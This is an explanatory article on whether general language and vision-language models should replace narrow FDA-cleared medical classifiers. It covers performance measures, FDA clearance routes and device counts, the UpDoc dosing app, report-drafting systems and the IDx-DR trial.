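# Replacing narrow validated classifiers with general language-model systems in high-stakes tasks

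## What is being replaced, and by what

A narrow classifier is a computer model built for one decision. It takes one kind of input, such as a head scan or a card payment, and returns a score for each of a few fixed categories. Hospitals and banks have relied on such models for years, and in medicine a regulator usually reviews each one before sale. Developers train general models on broad collections of text, images or both, with no single decision in mind, and then apply them to many tasks, including the ones that narrow classifiers do now. Some firms and researchers want general models to take over that work. Whether they should depends a good deal on the kind of general system and on a few measures that are easy to misread.

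### One scan through a narrow classifier

Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma is a typical product. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, allowed the product's Australian maker to sell it in April 2023. The public summary of that decision is detailed enough to trace how the product processes a scan (FDA, 2023).

The input is a CT scan of the brain, taken without contrast dye, from a patient aged 22 or over. A convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, scores the scan for four kinds of bleeding. The maker trained it on more than 200,000 brain scans labelled by radiologists. If any score is above a threshold, the software moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist. It does not mark a spot on the image, rule out a bleed, or move scans down the list, and a clinician still reads every scan.

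The threshold is where someone has to make a choice. For subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain, the maker reported three thresholds on thin-slice scans. At 0.014 the software flagged 98.0% of the scans with such a bleed, and left unflagged 89.4% of the scans without one. At 0.060 the figures were 93.9% and 96.5%, and at 0.083 they were 89.8% and 100%. The model is the same each time; only the cut-off has moved. These two percentages are the sensitivity and the specificity:

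- sensitivity = true cases flagged ÷ all true cases
- specificity = cases without the finding left unflagged ÷ all cases without the finding

(The 100% deserves some caution. The thin-slice tests shared 482 negative scans among four findings, so it means no false alarms in a fairly small sample.)

The performance measured at a threshold also depends on the data the maker tested it on. For bleeds between the brain and the skull, a threshold of 0.060 gave a sensitivity of 91.4% on slices up to 1.5 mm thick and 82.4% on thicker ones. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model is tested on and the data it is used on. Here, an ordinary difference in slice thickness was associated with a nine-point drop in sensitivity.

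### What a score is worth

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, which makes it awkward to compare two models by them. The usual remedy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random scan with the finding scores above a random scan without it. If two scans with a bleed score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the scan with the bleed scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The FDA (2024) cleared NeuroICH, another bleed detector, after a test on 376 head scans in which it had an AUC of 0.94.

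The AUC measures only how well the scores rank the cases. If every score in that example were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, although a score of 0.9 would become 0.09. A high AUC therefore does not show that the scores are probabilities, and a threshold of 0.014 need not mean that the software flags every scan with a risk of at least 1.4%.

For that reading the model has to be calibrated: its stated probabilities have to match observed frequencies. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms uses breast cancer as the example. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 of them turn out to have the disease. The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by size, take the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of positives, and average the gaps, giving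 fuller bins more weight. For a yes/no question, *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) writes it as

ECE = Σ P(i) × |o(i) − e(i)|

where P(i) is the fraction of all cases that fall in bin i, o(i) the observed fraction of positives there, and e(i) the mean predicted probability. The paper uses ten bins, but three are enough to show the working. Suppose a model scores 1,000 scans:

| Range of predictions | Scans | Mean prediction | Observed positives | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
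|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 800 | 0.05 | 16 (0.02) | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 150 | 0.40 | 30 (0.20) | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 (0.70) | 0.20 | 0.010 |

The model overstates the risk by 20 points for the 50 scans in the bottom row, which are the ones a hospital would act on first. The last column still adds up to only 0.064 because the 800 easy scans outweigh those 50.

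*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows that a model can have a calibration error of zero and still be useless, because it can get there by giving every case the average frequency. If 2% of a hospital's scans show a bleed, a model that gives every scan a 2% chance of one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any scan from any other. The measured error also changes with the number of bins. When a task has several options, many researchers bin only the probability of the top option and check how often it was right, which is a different quantity from the one in the table. An error of 0.06 in one paper is therefore not necessarily comparable to 0.06 in another.

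### Why most flags can be wrong

A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, and it depends on prevalence, meaning how common the finding is among the people scanned. Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives this likelihood, because each describes only one group, people with the finding or people without it.

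Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, in a hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed. Out of 10,000 scans, 200 have one, and the classifier flags 190 of them. The other 9,800 do not, and it flags 5% of those, which is 490. That makes 680 flags, of which 190 are right: about 28%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

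When a finding is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on specificity. In this example, raising the sensitivity from 95% to 99% increases that share only slightly, to 29%, while raising the specificity to 99% instead increases it to 66%. A scan that isn't flagged is much more likely to be classified correctly even before either change, since only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged scans contain a bleed.

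In real products, too, the share of flags that are correct falls as the condition becomes rarer. CuraRad-ICH, a yes/no detector of brain bleeds, had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.1% on 388 scans, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software. Of those scans, 213 (54.9%) had a bleed. The software flagged about 193 of them and about 12 of the other 175, so about 94% of its flags were correct. (The summary gives 89.1%, which is inconsistent with its sensitivity and specificity.) At a prevalence of 15%, the share of correct flags falls to 70%, and at 1% it falls to 11.8%. Another Innolitics record lists a detector of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, with a sensitivity and a specificity of just under 93% and a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 24.7%.

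Makers have good reason to fill their tests with positive cases, because a natural sample would need a great many scans to contain enough of a rare finding. But anyone who uses accuracy on a balanced test to predict false alarms on the ward will be badly wrong. The same problem arises in detecting card fraud, where honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

### General models

A narrow classifier learns from examples labelled for one task and can perform only that task. A model trained to find a collapsed lung on a CT scan, for example, could not find a broken rib until its maker retrained it from scratch, as Innolitics notes in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026; SaMD means "software as a medical device").

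A general model, or foundation model, is first trained on large, mostly unlabelled datasets, and developers can then adapt it to a particular use with further training, called fine-tuning. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a very light version in which the general model stays frozen and only turns each image into a list of numbers, which a small classifier learns to sort. Another light version adds small trainable parts, known as adapters, and leaves most of the original weights unchanged.

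Language models are general models trained on text, and they write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Vision-language models also handle images, and they come in two kinds. A contrastive model places images and descriptions in a shared numerical space, so a user can check which of several descriptions is closest to a scan, but it cannot write a report. A generative model takes an image and a question and writes an answer.

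The "specialists" in the title of that last paper are general models with extra medical training, not narrow classifiers. Zhong and colleagues tested 18 models on 12 public datasets and found that lightly fine-tuned generalists often matched or beat medical models used off the shelf. This result is useful for choosing a general model to start from, but it is not evidence that a generalist beats a cleared bleed detector, because the study only compared general models with one another.

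### Three arrangements under one name

People speak of general models "replacing" narrow classifiers when they mean one of at least three quite different arrangements.

One replacement is a general model fine-tuned to return a fixed list of findings. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared such a product from Aidoc, an Israeli firm. It checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 findings, among them appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. Aidoc locked the model after fine-tuning, so its weights no longer change and the same scan always produces the same output. Like the Annalise software, it takes a scan and returns a flag for each suspected finding, so every measure described above applies to it without adjustment. Aidoc tested it on 280 scans per finding, about half of them positive, with a target AUC above 0.95. The results ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction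 to 1.00 for spleen injury. The threshold can also be set differently. For appendicitis, the alternative settings range from a sensitivity of 99.3% with a specificity of 88.5% to a sensitivity of 96.5% with a specificity of 100%.

Another arrangement makes a generative model pick one option from a list. Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, told models to reply with a single letter and used the probabilities the models assigned to the letters as scores. They also tested decision models, which are general models with a final stage that returns a probability for each listed option instead of text. The list still limits the output in both cases, but the person who writes the question also writes the list and can change it quickly, so there may be no tested threshold for it.

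A model can rank cases well and still give many wrong answers. One of the tasks was to sort 400 brain MRI scans into four types. Qwen3.8-27B, an open generative model, reached an average AUC of 0.989, which is nearly perfect ranking, but only 61.5% of its answers were right. It never chose the type called FLAIR, because although its probability for FLAIR rose on FLAIR scans, another option's probability was still higher.

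The remaining arrangement is a free-text system, which might draft a whole radiology report or reply to a doctor's question in its own sentences. Nobody can list its possible outputs in advance, and in ordinary use it gives no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Even calculating sensitivity requires interpretation, because someone must first decide whether a phrase such as "a small bleed cannot be excluded" counts as a flag. The text may also mention a finding that nobody asked about, which could be real or made up. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the agency is still asking for comment on how to evaluate generative devices before sale.

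Most disputes about replacement confuse these arrangements. Supporters point out that the FDA has already cleared a foundation model, but that system has only 11 possible flags, so its clearance is not evidence about a chatbot that reads scans. Opponents point to models that make up findings in fluent prose. The Aidoc product cannot do that, though it can raise a false flag, such as flagging a healthy appendix. A new model that uses a fixed list gives the hospital a familiar kind of output, whereas free text is a different kind of output that the old tests no longer fit. According to Imaging Technology News (2026), Aidoc is also developing automated draft reports, so it may soon offer both kinds of system.

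### The FDA's routes to market

Five regulatory terms come up constantly in these arguments.

- 510(k) clearance is permission to sell a device that the FDA judges substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- The predicate is that earlier device. For the Annalise software it was InferRead CT Stroke.AI, which had a different algorithm and a different set of findings; for Aidoc's 11-finding product it was Aidoc's own detector of aortic dissection.
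- De Novo is the route for a new type of device that has no predicate but carries only low or moderate risk, and a device that passes can then serve as a predicate for others.
- Premarket approval is the most demanding route, meant for the highest-risk devices, and the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.
- Breakthrough designation gives the maker of a promising device for a serious condition closer contact with the FDA and priority in review.

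A product with a breakthrough designation still needs authorization before it can be sold. Aidoc's product, which covers 11 findings, received the designation on 7 August 2025 but was not cleared until January 2026. None of these regulatory routes applies to a bank's fraud model.

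## What the FDA has cleared since 1995

In 1995, long before deep learning, the FDA gave premarket approval to PAPNET, a computer system that rescreened Pap smears, the cell samples that laboratories examine for cervical cancer. PAPNET is usually credited as the first AI device on the US market, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The first radiology device on the FDA's own list is ImageChecker, from 1998, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA compiled this list retrospectively and first published it in 2021, with 343 devices going back to March 1997, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA releases database of 343 authorized AI-powered medical devices*, so PAPNET must have been added later. Even with such additions, the list has only 42 decisions up to the end of 2015.

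The category that matters most for radiology dates from 2018. That year the FDA granted a De Novo request from Viz.ai for software that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts a specialist. AI Health Global, a site that reviews health software, calls it the first De Novo for AI triage. The decision created a device category, 21 CFR 892.2080 in the federal regulations, for software that triages radiology scans and notifies a clinician. Other makers could then name Viz.ai's product as their predicate, and their own products became predicates in turn. The Annalise and Aidoc products described earlier both belong to this category. (Another De Novo of 2018 went to IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image.)

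Triage software has a limited role, and a case it misses keeps its ordinary place in the queue. This makes it fairly easy to argue that a new triage product resembles an old one, even when it flags a different condition. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) shows that the FDA was still clearing such products in the spring of 2026, including alerts for appendicitis and blocked arteries.

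### How many devices, and on what date

Most of the growth came after 2015. The version of the FDA's list dated 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, the latest from 29 June 2026. It includes 18 decisions for 2016, 114 for 2020, 226 for 2023 and 335 for 2025. Of the 1,614 entries, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,553 (96%) that came through 510(k), 40 De Novo decisions and 21 premarket approvals.

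Published counts for the end of 2025 differ, mostly because people read the FDA's list on different days. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) uses the version downloaded on 1 March 2026. Its figure for 2025 alone, 331, is the one news reports usually repeat, and MedTech Dive called it the highest in the agency's history.

| Count | What it covers | Basis |
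|---|---|---|
| 1,430 | All decisions to 30 December 2025 | Lee and Youn, list of 1 March 2026 |
| 1,433 | All decisions to 31 December 2025 | IntuitionLabs, list of 4 September 2026 |
| 1,451 | Total after the FDA's year-end update | Trade press, as cited by IntuitionLabs |
| 331 | Decisions in 2025 | Lee and Youn, list of 1 March 2026 |
| 335 | Decisions in 2025 | IntuitionLabs, list of 4 September 2026 |
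| 295 | Clearances in 2025 | Innolitics' own count, as cited by IntuitionLabs |

The FDA keeps adding older decisions to its list, so its counts for recent years tend to be too low. The list had 691 devices in October 2023. The September 2026 version has 807 with decision dates up to the day of that earlier count, so about one in seven was missing at the time. The figure of 1,451 is harder to explain, though it may include some decisions from early 2026.

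A bigger problem is that the entries don't correspond to distinct classifiers. Each entry is an authorization, so a new version of an old product counts again if it had its own submission. Many entries also aren't classifiers. The 86 authorizations in Innolitics' record for the second quarter of 2026 include a Canon CT scanner, software for planning shoulder surgery and a home test for flu and COVID-19. The figure of 1,600 cleared AI devices therefore overstates how many narrow classifiers the FDA has cleared.

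### Mostly radiology

Radiology accounts for 1,094 (76.5%) of the 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025, according to a study by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Pathology accounts for nine. Radiology's share was almost the same in September 2026, when Mesko counted 1,230 of 1,614 in radiology, followed by 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology.

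Although that total has been steady, radiology's share of new authorizations peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025, which Lee and Youn call the first significant decline on record. They say imaging dominates because hospitals digitized their scans early, large labelled datasets were available and the tasks are well defined. The big equipment makers could also add AI to machines they already sold.

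These shares are based on the FDA panel that reviewed each device, which sometimes doesn't match how the device is used. For example, a Bayesian Health tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is listed under gastroenterology and urology. But pathology has only nine devices, and no plausible reclassification would add enough to give it a long record. Claims about how well the FDA's system works for narrow classifiers rest overwhelmingly on radiology.

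### General models under an old name

None of these counts separates general models from narrow ones. On its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, and it encourages makers to mention such models in their public summaries. Without tags, outsiders have to rely on the wording of those summaries. Innolitics found that, as of 1 May 2026, only two 510(k) summaries used the phrase "foundation model". Both were for Aidoc triage products, which the FDA cleared on 7 January and 26 February that year.

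The FDA had almost certainly cleared tools built on general models earlier. In December 2024 it cleared an Aidoc tool that flags rib fractures, which Aidoc later announced as the first clearance based on its foundation model, CARE1. The public summary describes the tool only as a "deep learning algorithm" trained on labelled images. The trade press also linked CARE1 to an Aidoc tool that detects aortic dissection, cleared in May 2025, and its summary has the same wording.

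Innolitics lists 12 more devices that may contain a general model, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The summaries for four of them name a technique that developers of general models use. Qure.ai, for example, replaced the convolutional network in its chest X-ray tool with a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. Apple trained its hypertension feature on recordings from more than 86,000 people using self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without labels. But developers can also use either technique to build a model for one narrow decision, so neither technique shows that a device contains a general model.

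The evidence for the remaining eight devices comes from press releases, research papers and marketing. It is strong for the rib fracture tool, because Aidoc itself named the product, but weak for Paige Prostate, a cancer detector that the FDA authorized in 2021. Innolitics includes Paige Prostate while acknowledging that it predates Paige's foundation model and runs on an older design. Innolitics also lists a heart-rhythm tool from Tempus because the company has published research on transformers. The 14 devices are therefore better read as a list of candidates than as a count.

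DeepHealth brought another chest X-ray product to market in September 2026. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes it as detection software built on a foundation model. The software marks suspected abnormalities on the image, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first of its kind. Like the Aidoc triage tools, it points to findings and leaves the report to the radiologist.

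Some companies advertise a foundation model to hospitals but leave the term out of their FDA summaries. Innolitics thinks they do this on purpose, to keep the new product looking close to its predicate and to tell competitors as little as possible. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has seen the practice firsthand but also has a reason to make it sound clever. The summaries don't include a reason for the omission. Calling a foundation model "deep learning" is also accurate, even if it leaves out what is new.

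### What substantial equivalence rewards

To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device has the same intended use as the predicate. The technology may differ if the differences "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". Under this test, the breadth of the maker's claims for the device matters much more than the breadth of the model inside it.

Suppose a company has a general model that can recognize a hundred findings on a chest X-ray. If the company claims only that the model flags collapsed lungs for earlier reading, it can cite an existing triage product as its predicate and test its own software on a few hundred labelled X-rays. If it claims that the same model can interpret any chest X-ray, it will struggle to find a predicate with the same intended use. Without one, it has to take the De Novo route or seek premarket approval.

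The broader claim also takes longer to review. According to Innolitics, the median wait for traditional 510(k)s decided in the second quarter of 2026 was 170.5 days, while the two De Novo requests decided that quarter took 328 and 485 days. Even those two had narrow claims. One was for neuropacs, which sorts brain scans into patterns typical of Parkinson's disease and two similar disorders. The FDA allows it only as a supplement to a neurological assessment and other tests, and clinicians must rule out other causes themselves.

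After the first clearance, staying within the original claim saves even more time. A maker can submit some changes to its own device through a shorter procedure, the special 510(k), for which the median wait was 29 days. Lunit, a Korean company, used it to change both the model and the outputs of its mammography software. A company can therefore replace much of a product's internals quite quickly, as long as the purpose stays the same. This is probably a bigger reason than the choice of words that general models entered the market with so little notice.

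When the FDA clears a model by comparing it to an earlier product, whether the model is narrow or general, the clearance is evidence that it resembles that product and met the FDA's requirements, but usually not that patients do better with it. A review of 691 cleared devices, which IntuitionLabs cites, found that only 1.6% reported data from a randomized clinical trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. Companies eventually recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software defects.

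### A language model behind a dose calculator

The UpDoc app shows how much a narrow claim can cover. Adults with type 2 diabetes tell it about their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin by voice, chat or keypad, and it gives them instructions about their next doses. Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator. According to the FDA's published summary, both products work out the next dose from a plan set up by a clinician. UpDoc presented voice and chat as additional ways to enter data. The summary contains no mention of AI or a language model.

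A dose cannot change by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician decides otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December, 85 days later.

With the clearance, the FDA authorized a change control plan, which lets a maker update a device within agreed limits without a new submission. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every update to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

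Six months later, UpDoc announced that it had the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics was initially unsure whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one, but the law firm Steptoe treats the announced product as the one cleared in December. Steptoe says the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics suspects that this division is why the FDA accepted a 510(k) instead of requiring a De Novo request.

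The language model can still cause a wrong dose. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 140 and the app records 240, the calculator will work out the dose for 240. Innolitics also sees the main risk as whether the model extracts the right facts. The FDA's two public documents mention software testing and usability studies but give no rate for such errors. The change control plan requires data from a new input method to match manual entries exactly, but this requirement applies to later updates, not to the conversation feature the FDA had already cleared.

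### Has the FDA authorized generative AI?

Mesko wrote in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model. At about the same time, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a "generative AI-enabled device".

If UpDoc's description of its product is accurate, Mesko's statement is too broad, because a device containing a language model has had clearance since December 2025. Jamison may have meant only devices in which a language model generates the medical output. In that case, Jamison's statement could still hold, because a calculator sets the dose in UpDoc.

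The FDA's list is not enough to settle the question. Staff compile it mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, and the agency warns that it is not comprehensive. UpDoc's summary contains no such terms, so that search would find nothing there. The September version also covers decisions only through the end of June.

Dexcom's over-the-counter glucose sensors are another unclear case. They have had a generative AI feature since 2024, and the company maintained that the feature needed no FDA submission. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a version of the company's Stelo sensor with what Innolitics calls "AI-generated glucose insights", but Innolitics doesn't specify whether a language model writes them.

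Some of the confusion comes from the word "generative". In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data, including images, but no sign of large language models. SubtleHD-CT, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, produces a cleaner CT scan from a noisy one. Its output is new, so it is generative in a broad sense, but it can't answer a question or suggest a diagnosis. In arguments about replacing classifiers, "generative" nearly always refers more narrowly to models that compose open-ended content, usually text.

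In that narrower sense, the public record up to early December 2026 contains one cleared device with a language model, UpDoc, and no clear example of a device that gives its diagnosis or treatment advice as free text. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how to review such devices, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments. Some generative products reach patients without clearance. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data, and one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

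### Software that drafts radiology reports

Systems that draft radiology reports are the most likely to receive a first clearance. Three of them received breakthrough designation in 2026, but that designation does not permit their sale.

In March, Cognita's chest X-ray system reportedly became the first generative model in radiology to receive the FDA's breakthrough device designation. The vision-language model writes an initial report for a radiologist to review and finalize. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) cites the company's preliminary internal figures of an 18% gain in reading efficiency and improvements in detection of between 16% and 65%, depending on the finding.

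In June, Aidoc announced a designation for First Read, which also analyses chest X-rays and drafts text. Harrison.ai, whose name is also on the Annalise products, followed on 27 November with a system that uses the new image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports. In its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that radiologists in a pilot study finished their reports in 49% less time when they had a draft. In a separate internal test on 14 kinds of finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

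The numbers are promising, but they come from the companies and cover only part of what a hospital would need to know. The 63% is a share of the radiologists' misses, so it doesn't measure how many abnormalities the drafts missed that a radiologist would have caught, or how many the drafts made up. The time saving doesn't show whether radiologists noticed the mistakes in a draft.

A breakthrough designation is weak evidence that a product will reach the market. Harrison.ai states that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization, although two of its own four have. The figure presumably includes devices designated too recently to have been authorized yet. Harrison.ai also says that its drafting software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared it.

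Aidoc offers the closest comparison between products that flag findings from a list and products that write free text. It built both kinds on the same foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Its triage product, which can raise 11 flags, went from designation to clearance in five months. First Read, which drafts reports, had a designation but not clearance when Jamison spoke to MedTech Dive in the autumn.

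## The case for keeping narrow classifiers

People who want to keep narrow classifiers think it is right that Aidoc's flags reached the market before its drafted reports. Their main argument is that a narrow classifier has so few possible answers that anyone who knows the correct diagnoses can count its mistakes, and a hospital can work out most of what it needs to know from that count. This argument would hold even if a general model were somewhat more accurate.

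### From a short list to a known error rate

Take a classifier that answers yes or no. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so each result is a correct flag, a false flag, a miss or a correct negative. Testers don't have to interpret anything. They divide the counts to get the sensitivity and specificity, and they can also work out how far chance might have moved each figure. For a proportion p measured on n patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

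p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A sensitivity of 90% measured on 100 patients with the disease has a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%. With 400 such patients, the interval narrows to about 87% to 93%.

Free text does not come sorted this way. The American College of Radiology (2025) told the FDA that sensitivity and specificity still suit specific tasks, but that generative output needs additional measures, such as how often the model makes things up and whether it treats similar cases alike.

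Once a maker has measured the error rates at several thresholds, a hospital can choose which threshold to use. A hospital with one radiologist on at night might accept extra false flags to miss fewer bleeds, while a screening programme short of eye specialists might accept more missed cases to reduce false flags.

The rates are useful only if the hospital gets the model that the maker tested, which is why the maker locks it. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible", even when nobody can fully explain them. Generative devices may give different outputs for the same input and may depend on outside models that change often.

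A narrow device also has a stated use, so staff can tell when a case falls outside it. They do not need to understand neural networks to see that software for adult CT scans is the wrong tool for a child's MRI. FDA staff expect the limits of intended use to be harder to confirm for a generative model that can take on new tasks.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, warns that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not work for generative devices. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. A hospital with a working narrow classifier can reasonably question taking on that uncertainty.

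People who hold this view also insist that a tested rate applies only to the product that was tested. In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a clearance for a similar type of device. The American College of Radiology (2026) asked its members about the petition, and they objected that one clearance isn't evidence of the quality of a maker's work on other body areas or types of scan. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. In its letter, quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency noted that a company can hold a clearance without any experience of the processes used to develop the device.

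Most of these arguments, though, support limiting the output to a short list of answers, whatever model produces them. Aidoc's triage product contains a locked general model and passes every step. The benefits of narrow training itself are harder to identify. The developer of a single-purpose model can usually know what is in the training data, which FDA staff say is typically impossible for generative models. The developer can also build the model from parts that a clinician would recognize. Neither advantage prevents a narrow model from learning shortcuts, which are incidental features of its training images that correlate with the disease.

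### A complete case: IDx-DR

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Separate detectors search photographs for tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. The system returns a positive result, a negative result or a notice that the images are too poor. IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

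*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites, on 900 people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The system's maker funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software before the trial began, held the results in escrow and kept the maker from accessing either.

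Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider photographs of the same eyes and scanned their retinal thickness. Three expert readers, who could not see the software's results, graded the wider photographs by majority vote.

The researchers had discussed the goals with the FDA beforehand. They wanted a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%, and the trial would fail unless it could rule out true values below 75% and 77.5%. They obtained usable results from both the software and the experts for 819 people:

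| | Disease, according to the experts | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |

The raw sensitivity was 173/198, or 87.4%, and the raw specificity was 556/621, or 89.5%. Partway through the trial, the researchers recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to get enough cases. Their planned analysis corrected the specificity for this and gave a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The whole interval for specificity is above the goal. The interval for sensitivity is above the 75% floor but includes values below the 85% goal, so the trial left open whether the software's true sensitivity reaches 85%.

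Only one of the 25 misses was among the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight. The experts had no complete grading for another 40 people. If they had disagreed with the software about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the floor.

The software's sensitivity in the trial was about ten percentage points lower than the 97% an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference partly to novices taking the photographs and partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts assessed more than twice as much of the retina as the software did.

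The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, also reports a test of consistency. Three operators with two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. Five sets of images were unusable. Of the 24 people, 23 got the same result from all their usable sets, and the other got nine negatives and one positive.

The agency then turned much of this into rules for the whole category. Makers of similar software must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. They also need a protocol that specifies which changes could affect safety.

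Shared performance measures help clinics compare products and help makers check updates. AEYE-DS, a rival to IDx-DR for the same condition, had goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and reached 93.0% and 91.4% in a trial of 531 people, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. A clinic can roughly compare the two products, although the patients were different. When the maker of IDx-DR updated its software, it tested the new version on data from the original trial and got 87.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity, as Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records. That is a good check that the update broke nothing, but weaker evidence of how the software performs on new patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new prospective study that the company ran at eight sites for a handheld camera that captures less of the retina.

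The maker accepts contractual liability for the software's results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as an exceptional arrangement. Known error rates presumably make that risk easier to price. The 2018 trial did not measure whether the software prevented vision loss. Measuring patients' outcomes requires a different kind of study, such as MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI in mammography screening.

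### How little "validated" can mean

Few cleared devices have a record like that. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that a 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people. In November 2024 they checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of the 182, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

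Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period and the specialty. This association does not show that a lack of validation caused the recalls. "No reported validation" also means only that the FDA's public summaries mentioned none, so some makers may have done tests that outsiders cannot see. Having a publicly traded manufacturer was a stronger predictor, with 5.9 times the odds. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar link among 903 devices, though many of these devices probably appear in both studies.

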